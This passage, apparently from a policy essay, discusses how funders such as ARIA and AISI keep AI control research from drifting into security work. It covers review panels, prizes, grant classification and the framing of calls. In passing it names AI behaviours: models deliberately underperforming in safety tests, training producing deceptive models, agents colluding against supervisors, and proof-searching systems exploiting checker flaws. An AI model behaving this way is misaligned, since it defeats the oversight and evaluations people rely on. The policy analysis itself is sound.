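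| May 2026 | A new plan made society's resilience the main aim | International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple described the first decision. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call. A review panel with £18 million to award would probably have funded one of them. If Dalrymple was right about the companies, the grant would have added little research.

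Funding for tools stayed fairly close to the original plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded theory teams, mostly in mathematics and formal verification (proving properties of systems). Mathematicians could easily relabel existing work as "safe AI", but this was harder to sustain because the teams had to contribute to one shared set of modelling languages and Dalrymple expected them to change problems every few months if necessary.

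The applications moved further. In May 2026 ARIA published a £20 million call, equal to about a third of the programme's budget. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call would fund three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and another team to attack it. The main threat it describes is a growing number of skilled attackers who use AI. The call excludes projects without meaningful formal assurances or a plausible route into use, but it does not exclude projects whose only adversary is human.

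Some of this work would still help against a misaligned system. A sandbox with proven limits should contain an AI agent as well as it contains a hacker's program, and the original plan also aimed to make society less vulnerable to rogue AI. One of the suggested targets, making sure that proof checkers reject false proofs, is itself control research, because an AI system searching for proofs will find and exploit any flaw in the checker.

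Safeguarded AI did not drift, because ARIA announced the changes on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, and kept the original plan available. Still, the programme moved toward a neighbouring field in little more than two years, and it now depends more on other people's alignment research. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030" as an open question, because the value of the tools depends partly on how reliable those models are.

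Giving programme managers discretion protects unusual research from cautious reviewers, but not from a manager who changes their mind. A funder could require an outside review before a manager changes a programme's purpose, but still let the manager choose projects. Kraprayoon suggests spreading the risk by having several researchers serve fixed terms as managers of small, fast grants. One manager's mistake would then do less damage, although small grants cannot pay for large experiments.

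### Expert boards and mixed panels

On a mixed panel, specialists in the control problem can judge whether a proposal addresses it, while experts in machine learning or security judge whether its method is sound. This prevents a project on the wrong subject from winning funding just because it is well designed.

A minimum score for relevance can stop off-topic projects from winning funding on their other strengths. Suppose reviewers score relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the team out of 5, then average the results. A project on drone collisions that gets 1 for relevance and 5 for everything else averages 4.2, beating an AI control project that gets 4 in every category. Requiring at least 3 for relevance would exclude the drone project. AISI assesses the same five qualities, and under its rules research "must align" with the Alignment Project's objectives.

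A standing board can also compare each new call with the programme's original purpose and raise an objection if the meaning of a term has changed. But in a small field, its members may work with the applicants or hope to apply for funding themselves, and members from companies have an interest in the results. The Alignment Project also lets each funder in its coalition score applications by its own criteria. This makes it easier to attract partners, but they may not all mean the same thing by "relevant".

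### Prizes

A prize pays for a result, so researchers gain nothing by describing old work in new words. Reviewers' preferences also don't affect who wins, at least if the test is objective. Bengio and colleagues recommend prizes and advance market commitments alongside grants. In an advance market commitment, a government promises in advance to buy a product if someone develops one that meets its requirements.

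DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested teams objectively by planting software flaws for them to find. A similar prize for control research could reward teams for finding hidden goals that the organisers had planted in a model. Teams might then get good at finding planted goals without getting better at finding those that arise by accident. Much of alignment theory has no such test, so a funder that relied on prizes would tend to favour security and monitoring.

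Most competitors also pay for their own research and win nothing. A team that would need to spend $1 million for a 20% chance of winning needs a prize of at least $5 million to make entering worthwhile, even if it doesn't mind the risk. A company can bear that risk more easily than a doctoral student. Kraprayoon proposes advance commitments only where there are clear technical milestones, and gives the example of secure computing clusters for large training runs.

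### Publishing what each grant is for

The cheapest remedy may be for funders to classify every grant by whether the danger it addresses comes from the AI system, an outsider or an accident, and to publish the classification with the amount awarded. Anyone could then check for drift, especially if funders also published totals for each category of rejected proposals, without naming the applicants.

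If each grant took 15 minutes, two people working separately could each sort 750 grants in about five working weeks. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how well they agree, allows for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 grants and each labels ten as control research, but only five grants get that label from both. They agree on 90 of the 100 grants, but with so few control grants, they would agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. When agreement is this low, the funder should publish a range instead of a single total.

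The federation published how it classified each grant, so others can dispute its choices. But once a label affects next year's budget, applicants will write proposals with the label in mind. Classifying each grant again when it ends, based on what the researchers published, would reduce that problem. Defence agencies would probably have to leave out some projects.

### Budgets that outlast a minister

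A multi-year budget makes it harder for a new minister to move money to a more popular subject, but it protects only the items it lists. AISI's budget is planned years ahead, but the second round of alignment grants still did not open on time.

Signed grants give stronger protection. When ARIA changed direction, it let the existing application projects run to their scheduled end and left the tool builders' contracts unchanged. The £18 million was easy to move because ARIA had not yet awarded it. A funder that wants research to survive a change of leadership should therefore sign long agreements early, though this will make it harder to stop a project that is going badly.

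Kraprayoon suggests that the US Congress could create and fund a named fellowship so that it survives staff changes. The fellowship and its grants would cost about $40 million a year. A later Congress could still cut it, but only by voting openly or leaving a visible gap in the budget.

### One call, written broadly and then narrowly

Suppose a science ministry has £10 million for 20 grants on AI risk. It first drafts a call for proposals on "research to make AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy". Its second draft is limited to methods for detecting language models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, and applicants must assume that the model will try to avoid detection. A compromise is to fund any research on preventing harm from AI systems that work against the people responsible for them.

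| Proposal | Broad | Narrow | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hackers out of an AI company's servers | Yes | No | No |
| Stop delivery robots from hitting pedestrians | Yes | No | No |
| Search a model's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain why training sometimes produces deceptive models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Catch AI agents that collude against their supervisor | Yes | No | Yes |

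The narrow draft excludes the projects on hackers and delivery robots, but it also excludes two projects on the control problem. If deliberate underperformance turns out to be a minor issue, or if detecting it requires first understanding how training produces deception, the ministry will have paid 20 teams to study the wrong thing.

Suppose 20% of the money reaches the control problem under the broad draft, 70% under the compromise and 90% under the narrow one. The broad draft and the compromise spread it over several topics, half of which turn out to matter. The narrow draft concentrates it on a single topic, which matters with probability q. The expected useful spending is then

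broad: £10m × 0.2 × 0.5 = £1m

compromise: £10m × 0.7 × 0.5 = £3.5m

narrow: £10m × 0.9 × q = £9m × q

The narrow draft is better than the broad one if q is above 11%, but better than the compromise only if q is above 39%. These thresholds are based on invented numbers and would change with different ones. Still, few funders in a young field can be that confident about one topic, let alone one method. They can be much more confident that the control problem differs from network security. This favours a call that is strict about the problem and open about the method, as the Alignment Project's was.

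The ministry could also keep the narrow topic and set aside £2 million for other proposals that meet the compromise wording. With this reserve, the ministry would get £700,000 of useful research instead of none if the topic turns out to be wrong, but would lose £1.1 million of useful research if the topic is right.

The ministry could also review the topic regularly, as DARPA does every six months with AI Forge's challenges. This limits the damage from a mistake, but each review is also a chance to redefine the programme, and researchers need longer than six months to move into a new field. The ministry could let officials change the topics between rounds but require a public decision to change the problem. Under that rule, ARIA's director could still have cancelled the machine-learning strand on his own, but the move to cybersecurity would have needed someone else's approval.
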